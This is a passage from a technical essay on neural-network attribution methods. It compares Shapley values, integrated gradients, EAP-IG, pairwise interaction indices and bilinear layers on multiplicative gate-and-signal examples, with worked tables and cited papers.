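so integrated gradients divides a monomial in proportion to the exponents. The sizes of x and y don't affect the proportions. In effect it writes x²y as x × x × y, gives each factor a third, and lets x collect two of them. Cutting the Shapley value's switches into steps shows the transition: x gets 6 with one step, 7 with two, and 8 − 2/m with m.

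Squares like this arise in a transformer when one upstream number reaches a product by two routes, as X did when it fed both the query and the key. Suppose the resulting score multiplies a value y from another token, and ignore the softmax. The output is then proportional to X²y. If X is treated as one component, its Shapley value is half the output. If the query, key and value are treated as three components, each gets a third, so X gets two thirds in total because it supplies both the query and the key. Integrated gradients credits X with two thirds either way. Kumar and colleagues raise a related objection that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the Shapley values of the others, even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same.

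Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare the Shapley value with integrated gradients on x¹⁰⁰y. When both inputs are 2 above the baseline, the output is 2¹⁰¹, and the Shapley value credits half to each input. They call this "unsophisticated, not to mention intuitively incorrect", because we know the formula and can see that x is a factor 100 times and y only once. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x and 1/101 to y, which they consider much more equitable.

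The intuition that x matters more than y is right for small adjustments. Raising x by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising y by 1% raises the output by only 1%. But resetting either input to its baseline removes the entire output, so x and y matter equally to someone deciding which one to delete. The example counts against the Shapley value only if attributions should reflect small adjustments.

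The two methods also give different answers for bottlenecks. For the minimum of x and y at (1, 3), with zero baselines, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x, the smaller input, because only x limits the output along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the minimum stays at zero until both inputs take their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

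### What the uniqueness theorems settle

Shapley values and path methods both have uniqueness theorems, but these theorems don't settle which method to use. Most of them rely on *linearity*, which means that if one function is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Linearity lets us break a complicated function into simple pieces, attribute each piece and add up the results.

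For the Shapley value, the pieces are synergies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate a 1997 result by Michel Grabisch that it is the only linear method that divides every synergy equally. For gradient-based methods, they break the synergies down further, into monomials. This works for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series around each point. Networks built from smooth parts such as Swish and softmax are analytic. They also require that the attributions for ever longer Taylor approximations approach the attributions for the function itself. They prove that a linear method satisfying this continuity condition is fully determined by how it divides monomials. Integrated gradients is the only such method that divides them in proportion to the exponents.

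An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows the procedure. They attribute (x + y)³ at (5, 1), with zero baselines, where the output is 216. Expanding the cube gives four monomials:

| Term | Value | Shapley credit for x | Integrated gradients credit for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 3x²y | 75 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 3xy² | 15 | 7.5 | 5 |
| y³ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 170 | 180 |

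The remainder, 46 or 36, goes to y. All of the disagreement comes from the two mixed terms.

These theorems reduce the problem of dividing credit in a huge network to the problem of dividing credit for a single monomial. This is useful, but the theorems don't establish how to divide credit for a monomial, because they take that rule as a premise.

Other theorems start from axioms that look less like splitting rules. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the standard axioms when inputs are continuous, so singling out one method requires further axioms. For integrated gradients they add *proportionality*, which says that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, credit must be proportional to the inputs. Integrated gradients splits the cube into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value splits it into 170 and 46. For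 the Shapley value they add *demand monotonicity*, which says that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it must not lower that input's credit. Integrated gradients violates this for the minimum of x and y. If y stays at 1 and x rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the credit for x drops from 0.9 to 0, because y has become the smaller input.

Proportionality and demand monotonicity both seem reasonable, but no method can satisfy both along with the other axioms on the list. Someone who has no view on whether to split the credit for x²y into 6 and 6 or 8 and 4 will probably find it no easier to choose between the two axioms.

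Some of the uniqueness claims were also wrong as first stated. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only path methods, the family that includes integrated gradients, satisfy a set of basic axioms. But the theorem they cited applies to costs that never fall as demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall as an input rises. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gave a counterexample and repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input get negative credit if moving any input from its baseline toward its actual value never lowers the output.

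The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats symmetric inputs alike. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) showed that other single-path methods can also meet the 2017 paper's symmetry condition. The condition applies only when the two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and another path everywhere else. The condition therefore doesn't determine how to split 2 × 3, where the input values differ.

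*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes the gap for paths that never turn back by also requiring that the choice of units not affect the split. If g is measured in units of 2 and v in units of 3, both factors equal 1, the function becomes 6 × g × v, and symmetry gives each factor 3. This is perhaps the best argument for the even split, since the only property of the product it uses is that swapping the factors leaves it unchanged. But it won't persuade people who prefer the all-to-signal rule, because their case depends on the rest of the model, which the formula g × v leaves out.

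Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it improbable that one best method exists, and recommend choosing according to the application.

### Choosing a path

A *path method* can follow any route from the baseline to the actual input. For each input, it multiplies the gradient by the input's change at each small step and adds up the results. Integrated gradients is the path method that uses a straight line.

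The credit each factor of a product receives can be drawn as an area. With g on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, the path runs from (0, 0) to (2, 3) inside a rectangle with an area of 6. The area below the path is the credit for g, and the area above it is the credit for v. A straight path cuts the rectangle in half, so each factor gets 3. If the factors move one at a time, the synergy goes to the one that moves last. When g moves first, the path follows the bottom edge and then climbs the right-hand side, so there is no area below it and v gets all 6 units. When v moves first, g gets all 6.

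The two paths along the edges correspond to the two orders that the Shapley value averages. The all-to-signal rule keeps only the order in which the gate moves first. The gate opens to its actual level while there is no signal, and then the signal arrives and gets credit for everything that passes through. Sundararajan and Najmi give a similar example with three factors of 1, where one fixed order assigns the whole output to the last factor. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to average only over orders that put causes before their effects. They object that the results depend heavily on how much the researcher knows about the causes.

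A curved path splits the credit somewhere in between. If g grows as 2t and v as 3t², with t running from 0 to 1, then v lags behind g relative to their final values. The area below the path is 2, so g gets 2 and v gets 4. Paths that turn back can even give one factor more than the whole output. If g rises to 4, v rises to 2, g falls back to 2, and then v rises to 3, g gets −4 and v gets 10, which still add up to 6. Non-decreasing positivity is meant to exclude such results.

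Researchers sometimes change the path for reasons unrelated to products. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise in the attributions. This may well improve attributions for images, but changing the path can also change how credit for a product is split.

### Choosing a baseline

For a product of two factors, the Shapley value and integrated gradients agree at every baseline. Each factor's credit is its own change times the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values:

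credit for g = (g − g′) × (v + v′)/2

credit for v = (v − v′) × (g + g′)/2

In the running example this gives:

| Baseline (g′, v′) | Change to explain | Credit for g | Credit for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 5 | 1 |

So a researcher who splits synergies evenly can still get very different attributions, and either factor can get the larger share.

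Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a zero vector for each token. They acknowledge that the zero vectors don't correspond to any real text. With a black image, black pixels can get no credit because they equal their baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a picture of a blackbird, which the model may recognise by its black pixels.

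This effect is sometimes useful. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a loan applicant whom a model has rejected. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know what the signal contributed given the gate's actual value can set the gate's baseline to that value.

We can also average over many baselines from the data, but the result depends on whether we draw the two factors together or separately. Sundararajan and Najmi take the product of two features that are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The average output is 0.5, so when both features are 1, the credit to divide is 0.5. If we draw the two baseline values separately, half the pairs contain a 0 and a 1, so the average output falls to 0.25 and the credit to divide rises to 0.75. In a gated MLP, both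 factors come from the same vector and may well be correlated. Separate draws would then include combinations that the model rarely or never produces.

### Crediting components inside the network

Path methods usually start from the model's input, but we can extend them to internal components. As the input moves along a straight line, the neurons' activations change too, following a path that the network's computations determine. *Conductance*, which Lundstrom and colleagues describe, multiplies a neuron's gradient by the change in its activation at each point and adds up the results. They note that the activations' path can reverse direction even when the input's path is straight.

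The shape of the internal path can make the split uneven. Suppose the input to a gated MLP grows steadily from zero. The signal rises in a straight line from 0 to 3, while Swish raises the gate from 0 to 2. Because Swish rises slowly at first, most of the gate's growth happens when the signal is already large. The gate therefore receives about 3.3 of the 6 units of credit, and the signal about 2.7.

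A common method of this type for language models is *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). It searches for circuits by scoring the connections, or edges, between attention heads and MLPs. The direct way to score an edge is to run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", replace the edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", and measure how much worse the model predicts "are". GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges, so doing this for each one is slow.

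Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from a single gradient. Let z be the sending component's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. The score is

(z′ − z) · (gradient of the loss on the clean prompt)

where the loss measures how badly the model does the task, and the gradient is taken at the receiving component's input. Apart from the sign, this is gradient × input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over m blends of the two prompts. The blending happens in the vectors that represent the tokens, since nobody can write a sentence that is 40% "key" and 60% "keys".

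If we score the two factors of g × v in this way, with corrupted values of zero, EAP gives each factor 6, ignoring the sign. An exact average of the gradient would give each 3. Hanna and colleagues use five blends, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way to the clean prompt. If both factors grow in proportion, the average gradient is 60% of its final value, so each factor gets 3.6. The formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts at the corrupted prompt instead and stops one step before the clean one. With five steps, it would give each factor 2.4. The two versions therefore assign totals of 7.2 and 4.8 to an output of 6, although both credit purely additive components correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that attributions add up and using more steps if they don't.

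Using more steps would not fully restore completeness in EAP-IG, because the method multiplies a component's total change by the average gradient instead of multiplying the change at each step by the gradient there. In the Swish example, even an exact average gives the gate 3 units and the signal 2.7, leaving 0.3 unassigned.

Hanna and colleagues suspect that an accurate integral isn't very important for finding circuits. They also suggest that few steps are enough because activations on the clean and corrupted prompts are probably close together. If so, there is less synergy to divide. For example, when g moves from 1.9 to 2 and v from 2.9 to 3, their product changes by 0.49, and only 0.01 of that is synergy.

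They compare several variants, which would treat a product differently. Marks and colleagues' variant blends the activations themselves, one layer at a time. If g and v come from different layers and neither affects the other, each moves while the other stays at its full value. Both then get 6, so the product is double-counted again. Another variant, which takes less compute, averages the gradients at just the two prompts. For a single product this gives exactly the Shapley split, because each factor's change multiplies the average of the other's two values. This variant did about as well as EAP-IG on five of their six tasks.

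All of these methods leave the researcher to choose the corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both need one that aligns with the clean prompt. In the earlier example, the model refuses a dangerous request with a gate of 2 and a signal of 3. If a researcher picks a harmless request as the corrupted prompt, and the gate falls to 0 while the signal stays at 3, EAP-IG gives all 6 units of credit to the gate. If another researcher picks a prompt on which the gate stays at 2 and the signal falls to 0, the signal gets all 6. The two researchers will name different components as responsible for the same refusal, even though they used the same method.

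## Can the interaction be reported whole instead of being split?

Relevance propagation, Shapley values and path methods all produce one number per component, so each has to divide the synergy. The alternative is to credit the synergy to the set of components that produced it. For y = g × v, with gate g = 2, signal v = 3 and zero baselines, the gate and the signal each get 0 alone and the pair gets 6, so there is no need to choose between splitting the 6 equally and giving it all to the signal.

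Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a product like this a pure interaction. They argue that if a function only combines two inputs, a method should report zero for everything except that pair. Splitting the interaction can also make different cases look the same. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, describe a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions when both inputs are on as when both are off. If each input alone adds 1 to the output, reporting the interaction separately distinguishes the two cases, because with both inputs on, each contributes 1 and the pair contributes −2.

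Crediting the pair as a whole still requires choosing a baseline, and the pair's score depends on that choice. If either factor equals its baseline, the score is zero.

### Four ways to score a pair

An *interaction index* is a rule that scores sets of components as well as single ones, usually up to some maximum size, called its order. Most indices start from the synergy of two components i and j when a set T of others is already switched on:

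Δᵢⱼ(T) = F(T, i, j) − F(T, i) − F(T, j) + F(T)

Here F lists the components that are on, and the rest stay at their baselines. When T is empty, the value is the synergy defined earlier. In a model with more than two components, the value usually depends on T, and the indices average it differently.

The oldest is the *Shapley interaction index*. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, trace the version for pairs to Guillermo Owen in 1972 and the version for larger sets to Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens in 1999. It fuses i and j into one player, puts all the players in a random order, and averages the pair's synergy given whatever came before:

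Iᵢⱼ = Σ_T [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

where n is the number of components and t is the size of T. Single components get their ordinary Shapley values. For g × v, the pair gets 6 and the factors get 3 each, which makes 12. The double count is back.

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the *Shapley–Taylor index* to add up. At order two, each single component gets only its main effect. For pairs, the index puts all the components in a random order without fusing any, and averages the synergy of i and j given the components that precede both:

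STᵢⱼ = (2/n) × Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. For g × v this gives 6 to the pair and nothing to either factor.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as curve fitting. They look for scores e that predict the output for every set S of components that could be on:

F(S) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where e₀ is the output with everything off, and the sums run over the members of S and the pairs inside S. The scores must be exact when everything is off and when everything is on. In between, they minimise a weighted squared error. With single scores only, the best fit is the Shapley value. With pairs allowed, g × v again gives 6 to the pair and 0 to each factor.

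*Integrated Hessians*, the method of Janizek and colleagues, applies integrated gradients to its own result. The credit that integrated gradients gives to component i is itself a function of the inputs, so we can ask how much component j contributed to it:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

with the second derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). For g × v that derivative is 1 and αβ averages 1/4, so the gate–signal entry is 6/4 = 1.5. The signal–gate entry is also 1.5, and the pair gets 3 in total. The other 3 units stay with the single factors, 1.5 each. The even split gave the gate 3 units, and Integrated Hessians traces half of them to the signal's value and half to the gate's own.

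To see what happens with three factors, take the earlier mixture-of-experts product, with a router weight r of 0.5, so that r × g × v = 3. If the report stops at pairs, the results are:

| Index | g × v: pair | g × v: each factor | r × g × v: each pair | r × g × v: each factor | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 12 and 7.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 and 3 |
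| Faith-Shap | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 6 and 3 |
| Integrated Hessians | 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6 and 3 |

### The choice returns one level up

Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap would assign all 3 units to the triple if the report included interactions up to order three. If the report stops at pairs, the three-way synergy has to be divided among smaller subsets, and the indices divide it differently.

The gate and signal have a synergy only if the router is already on. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one unit, and the router comes before it in half of the orders, so the pair gets half of 3, or 1.5. In the Shapley–Taylor index, the router comes before both of the others in a third of the orders, so the pair gets a third of 3, or 1. Faith-Shap gives each pair 1.5 and each single factor −0.5 because its scores are also fitted to the partial cases. With two factors on, the true output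 is 0. The Shapley–Taylor scores predict 1, while the Faith-Shap scores predict 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. With one factor on, Faith-Shap is less accurate, predicting −0.5 instead of the correct 0. Its total squared error over the six partial cases is 1.5, half that of Shapley–Taylor.

Shapley values and integrated gradients treat exponents differently, and the same difference also arises when credit is assigned to pairs of variables. For x²yz, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair a third of the credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a gradient-based alternative called Sum of Powers, which gives 3/8 to each pair containing x and 1/4 to the pair yz.

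Tsai and colleagues explain why this keeps happening. Extended to pairs, the four axioms that single out the Shapley value allow many indices, so each index needs a further requirement:

| Index | Scores add up | Pure pair stays with the pair | Distinctive requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | no | a pair's score is one member's Shapley value with the other always on, minus its value with the other always off |
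| Shapley–Taylor | yes | yes | synergies too large to report go only to the largest sets in the report |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | best fit to the outputs with some components off |
| Integrated Hessians | yes | no | each component's entries add up to its integrated gradients credit |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat the second "no" for Integrated Hessians as a fault. They fix it by assigning main effects and pair synergies whole, then applying the method to what is left. With this change, g × v gives 6 to the pair, but r × g × v still leaves 0.33 with each factor. Whether the original method is at fault depends on the question. Its single entries help explain an integrated gradients score, but they mislead someone looking for components that work only in combination.

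Interaction indices can disagree even on the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, so the total is 11 − 55 × 0.1 = 5.5. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the values used to build the example. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each person 0, since one person working alone achieves nothing. It therefore divides all 5.5 units among the 55 pairs, at +0.1 each, which makes cooperation look helpful. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0.

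An example from Dhamdhere and colleagues points the other way. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three components are on. No component can turn the output on alone, and Shapley–Taylor gives a third to each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, which they find unexpected, and −2 to the triple. Faith-Shap's formula at order two also gives every pair 0, and it credits each component with a third. An engineer could conclude from one index that the behaviour consists entirely of pairwise interactions, and from another that it has none. Neither reading is wrong about the function, and reporting interactions up to order three would remove the conflict between Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap.

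### Layers whose weights are pairs

Some layers never need more than pairs. The bare product that Shazeer tried in place of SwiGLU, (xW ⊙ xV)W₂, is a *bilinear layer*. Each of its hidden units multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, and we can expand the result:

(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ) × (Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼ × xᵢxⱼ

The numbers wᵢvⱼ form a table of pairwise interactions that depends only on the weights. In the earlier example, where parts A and B each supplied some of the gate and some of the signal, the four products are 1.5 for A with itself, 1 for B with itself, and 3 and 0.5 for the two combinations of A with B. Swapping the gate and the signal only exchanges the 3 and the 0.5, so their sum stays at 3.5.

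Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, compares a bilinear layer with an ordinary ReLU layer. We can write either layer as a linear function of the input multiplied by a modifier. In the ReLU layer, the modifier is 1 for units that fire and 0 for the rest, and in general the only way to find it is to run the layer. Sharkey calls that circular, because we would already need to understand the nonlinear step. In the bilinear layer, the modifier is another linear function of the input.

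Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) read such tables from trained models in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. In a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, they studied a circuit, which they say they cherry-picked, for an output feature connected with phrases like "not good". The feature's largest interactions paired negation-word features with sentiment-word features. Interactions within each kind were negligible, so the output feature needed both kinds.

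They also rewrite each table as a sum of squares, using its eigenvectors, which are directions in the input space that don't interact with each other. For g × v this gives

gv = (g + v)²/4 − (g − v)²/4

or 6.25 − 0.25 at the usual values. The two terms add, so each has a definite size, but they belong to the sum and the difference of the factors rather than to the gate and the signal. In the language models that Pearce and colleagues tested, a single eigenvector predicted an output feature's activity with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two brought it above 0.75.

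A developer has to give up Swish to get all this. In Pearce and colleagues' tests on small models, the loss (prediction error) after training on the same amount of data was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU. With equal training time, the gap almost vanished, at 1.337 against 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually flattening its Swish functions into straight lines over 120 million tokens of further training, then training on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same extra training and no conversion.

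Those drawbacks look modest, but the account is exact for only one layer at a time. A second bilinear layer multiplies sums of pairs, so its output can contain products of four original inputs, and a tenth layer's can contain products of 1,024. The account also doesn't cover the softmax in attention. Sharkey writes out the complete expression for a transformer with one bilinear MLP, treating the attention patterns as given, and leaves deeper ones as "lengthy exercises for the reader". Pearce and colleagues add that the analysis must start from meaningful output directions. Except in shallow models, these come from features learned on a dataset, so the weights alone aren't enough.

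### The number of possible sets

For most models we have to measure interactions by running the model, and there are far too many to measure one by one. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens and about 166 million triples. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which make about 528 million pairs. Exact values for the Shapley-based indices take even more computation, because they need the model's output for every possible set of components, and the number of sets doubles with each component added.

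Better estimation reduces the computation needed, but only up to a point. On film reviews of 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 model runs to estimate Faith-Shap's pair scores to a fixed accuracy, against about 2,800 for Shapley–Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. Janizek and colleagues estimated that the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours on a small network with 500 inputs, even with rough sampling. Integrated Hessians scales better because standard software can compute the second derivatives for all pairs together. It fails on ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues first replace ReLU with a smooth approximation. Models that use Swish are already smooth and don't need this replacement.

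Newer methods for language models avoid scoring every set by relying on *sparsity*, the observation that a few interactions usually account for most of the output. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) hides different subsets of the input and records how the output changes. It chooses the subsets with an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Here the message is the list of inputs that take part in a large interaction. *SPEX* handles about 1,000 inputs, while earlier interaction indices stopped at around 20.

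One example is a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive by itself. SPEX instead reports the positive effect of the two words together. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs one at a time.

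For 100 inputs and interactions of up to five, SPEX still needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model. That is few compared with the 75 million possible sets of five, but a lot for one explanation from a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold. It relies on the fact that large interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if a set of three matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. Small decision trees learn such patterns easily, so the method trains a set of them to imitate how the model responds when words are hidden, then reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on two tasks, one with film reviews and one with captioned images.

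On both tasks, more than 80% of the immediate subsets of important sets were also important. This is partly because the method represents a function with Fourier coefficients, which measure departures from the average over all ways of hiding the inputs, much like the analysis of variance. For g × v, the four combinations of on and off give outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 6, with an average of 1.5. The coefficients for the gate, the signal and the pair all have a size of 1.5 too. A pure product therefore looks perfectly hierarchical, even though neither factor has any effect alone. The 80% figure is useful for designing a search, but it doesn't show that the members of large interactions also have large main effects.

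Kang and colleagues chose these coefficients because an earlier algorithm that searched for synergies directly failed by amplifying noise. Simple formulas turn the coefficients into Shapley values, Faith-Shap scores or any other common index, so a researcher can run the computationally heavy search once and compare several conventions on the result.

### Choosing one component anyway

One objection to reporting the interaction whole is that engineers act on components. Someone editing or monitoring a model needs to know where to intervene, and an answer of "the gate and the signal together" may seem to postpone that decision.

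For removal, the undivided account can make the decision better. Suppose the output is g × v + z, with g = 2, v = 3 and z = 4, so the total is 10, and the engineer wants to reduce it as much as possible:

| Scores used | Scores for g, v, z | Remove one | Remove two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 3, 3, 4 | z, output falls by 4 | z and g, falls by 10 |
| Single removals | 6, 6, 4 | g, output falls by 6 | g and v, falls by 6 |
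| Pair 6, z alone 4 | no ranking | g, output falls by 6 | g and z, falls by 10 |

The even split picks the wrong component when the engineer can remove only one. Single removals pick the wrong two, because removing v achieves nothing once g is gone. The interaction account gives the best choice in both cases, although it never ranks the three components. (In the rows with a tie between g and v, either would do.)

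Butler and colleagues automate the same reasoning. They search their fitted function for the group of inputs whose removal should change the output most. Removing these groups changed the model's output over 20% more than removing groups chosen by scoring inputs separately. They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on a question-answering test. Accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than scoring each head separately did.

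Monitoring may be even simpler when a network multiplies two numbers in one place, as in a gated MLP, because an engineer can record the product directly. In the refusal example, a monitor on g × v would drop to 0 if the gate closed, but a monitor on the signal alone would not detect the change. Two attention heads in different layers may have no single place where their effects meet, so the monitor would have to track both.

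Editing is harder. Removing either factor eliminates the 6 units, so the pair's score gives no reason to remove one rather than the other. The choice depends on what else each factor does. A bilinear layer's table helps because it lists every other input that a given input interacts with. For other models, the engineer has to test the edits on other prompts.

The objection still applies when people need a short list. A reviewer who receives 200 coefficients for a single answer will probably ask which ten attention heads matter most. Ranking the heads requires dividing each interaction among its members, so the list again depends on the convention.

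## Does the split change when the same function is written differently?

With some methods, the credit a component gets also depends on the order in which the software does the multiplications, even though the order doesn't affect the model's output.

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. *Implementation invariance* requires an attribution method to give two such networks the same attributions. They argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, without reference to the steps in between. They add that a network often has more freedom than it needs, so training could arrive at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and the explanations shouldn't depend on which one it finds.

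Single removals and Shapley values assign the same credit in both networks because they use only the function's outputs. Path methods do too, because they use the function's gradients, which are also the same. The chain rule guarantees that multiplying the gradients of the steps gives the gradient of the whole function, however we divide the calculation into steps. Gradient × input is invariant for the same reason, even though it counts every product twice. Relevance propagation replaces gradients with ratios of finite amounts, which have no chain rule in general, so its split can depend on how the function is written.

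The counterexample from 2017 uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, and both give 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. If the constant gets no share of the relevance, the basic rule for sums gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. This case is easy to fix by letting the constant keep its own share, so that both networks give 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the constant. Sarpong and Commey describe relevance propagation as implementation invariant only for standard rules on specific families of networks, and those families are evidently narrow.

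The requirement concerns inputs, which both networks share. It is harder to apply to neurons or attention heads, since two equivalent networks may have none in common. A weaker version still makes sense for them. If two programs multiply the same components in different orders, each component should get the same credit in both.

### Moving the brackets

Applying the even split to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 one multiplication at a time gives credit that depends on the grouping. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the last step multiplies 6 by 4, so the 4 gets 12 units and the 6 gets 12, which the 2 and 3 share equally, getting 6 each. If the program computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

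Longer products make the split more uneven. In a chain of ten factors, the last one multiplied in gets half of the credit and each of the first two gets 1/512.

The earlier mixture-of-experts product has three factors: a router weight of 0.5, a gate of 2 and a signal of 3, with an output of 3. Usually the expert multiplies its gate and signal first, and the router weight then multiplies the result, so the router gets 1.5 of the credit and the other two get 0.75 each. If a programmer instead multiplied the router weight into the gate first, the output would be the same, but the signal would get 1.5 and the router 0.75.

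Achtibat and colleagues derived a version of the even split for N factors. If three factors multiply to 24, it gives 8 to each, regardless of how the product is bracketed. But the software has to treat the whole product as one operation, and someone has to decide what counts as a factor. If one of the factors is 4 and a programmer writes it as 2 × 2, the product has four factors that get 6 each, so the two that replaced the 4 get 12 in total instead of 8.

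Sums can have the same problem under an unusual rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* suggests dividing a sum's relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of its terms. For 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, adding the first two terms first gives credits of 0.6, 0.4 and 1, while adding the last two first gives 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The ordinary rule gives 3, −2 and 1 in either order.

### One trained network, two orders

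Weiqiu You, Siqi Zeng and colleagues tested the effect on a trained network in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, its output is QKᵀV, where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns. Matrix multiplication allows either bracketing:

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

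Two networks with the same weights each computed one side of this equation. Both correctly recognised 85% of handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Each image became a sequence of 196 positions, with vectors of length 32. The first order builds a 196 × 196 table of scores, while the second builds a 32 × 32 table and needs about a sixth as many multiplications. An engineer could easily switch from the first to the second for speed.

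The two networks' attributions had a correlation of 0.79 under AttnLRP, which uses the even split. The correlation was 1 under both integrated gradients and leave-one-out ablation, which here sets one pixel at a time to zero. It had to be 1 for these two methods because they depend only on the function.

In (QKᵀ)V, the value gets half of the credit and the query and key get a quarter each. The key and value come from the attended position and the query comes from the attending position, so the attended position gets three quarters of the credit. In Q(KᵀV), the query gets half, so the two positions get equal credit. The figure of 0.79 comes from one small network and could be quite different in others, but the shift in the query's share from a quarter to a half follows from the rule itself.

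Implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient for accurate attributions, according to You and colleagues. Attributions from integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out effects, while those from AttnLRP had correlations of 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

The same comparison doesn't work for standard attention, which computes softmax(QKᵀ)V. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for that position, so the program must compute the scores before multiplying by the values. Combining keys with values first would generally change the output. The two networks would then compute different functions, so a difference in their attributions wouldn't show that the split depends on how a function is written.

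The split can still depend on how the products after softmax are written, though. Instella-MoE adds an extra gate to attention's output. A program can apply this gate to the weighted sum of values, or to each value before the attention weights combine them, and get the same result. A rule that halves credit at each multiplication gives the attention weights a quarter of the credit in the first case and half in the second.

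### The only symmetric rule that ignores brackets

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, asked which rules are immune to bracketing. They considered products of factors greater than 1 and put four conditions on the rule:

- It is local, meaning that the shares depend only on the two numbers in the current multiplication, with the same formula every time.
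- It is complete, so the two shares add up to the incoming relevance.
- It is symmetric, so exchanging the factors exchanges their shares.
- It is continuous, so a tiny change in a factor can't make the shares jump.

They proved that exactly one such rule gives every factor the same credit under all bracketings:

R_g = log g / (log g + log v) × R, R_v = log v / (log g + log v) × R
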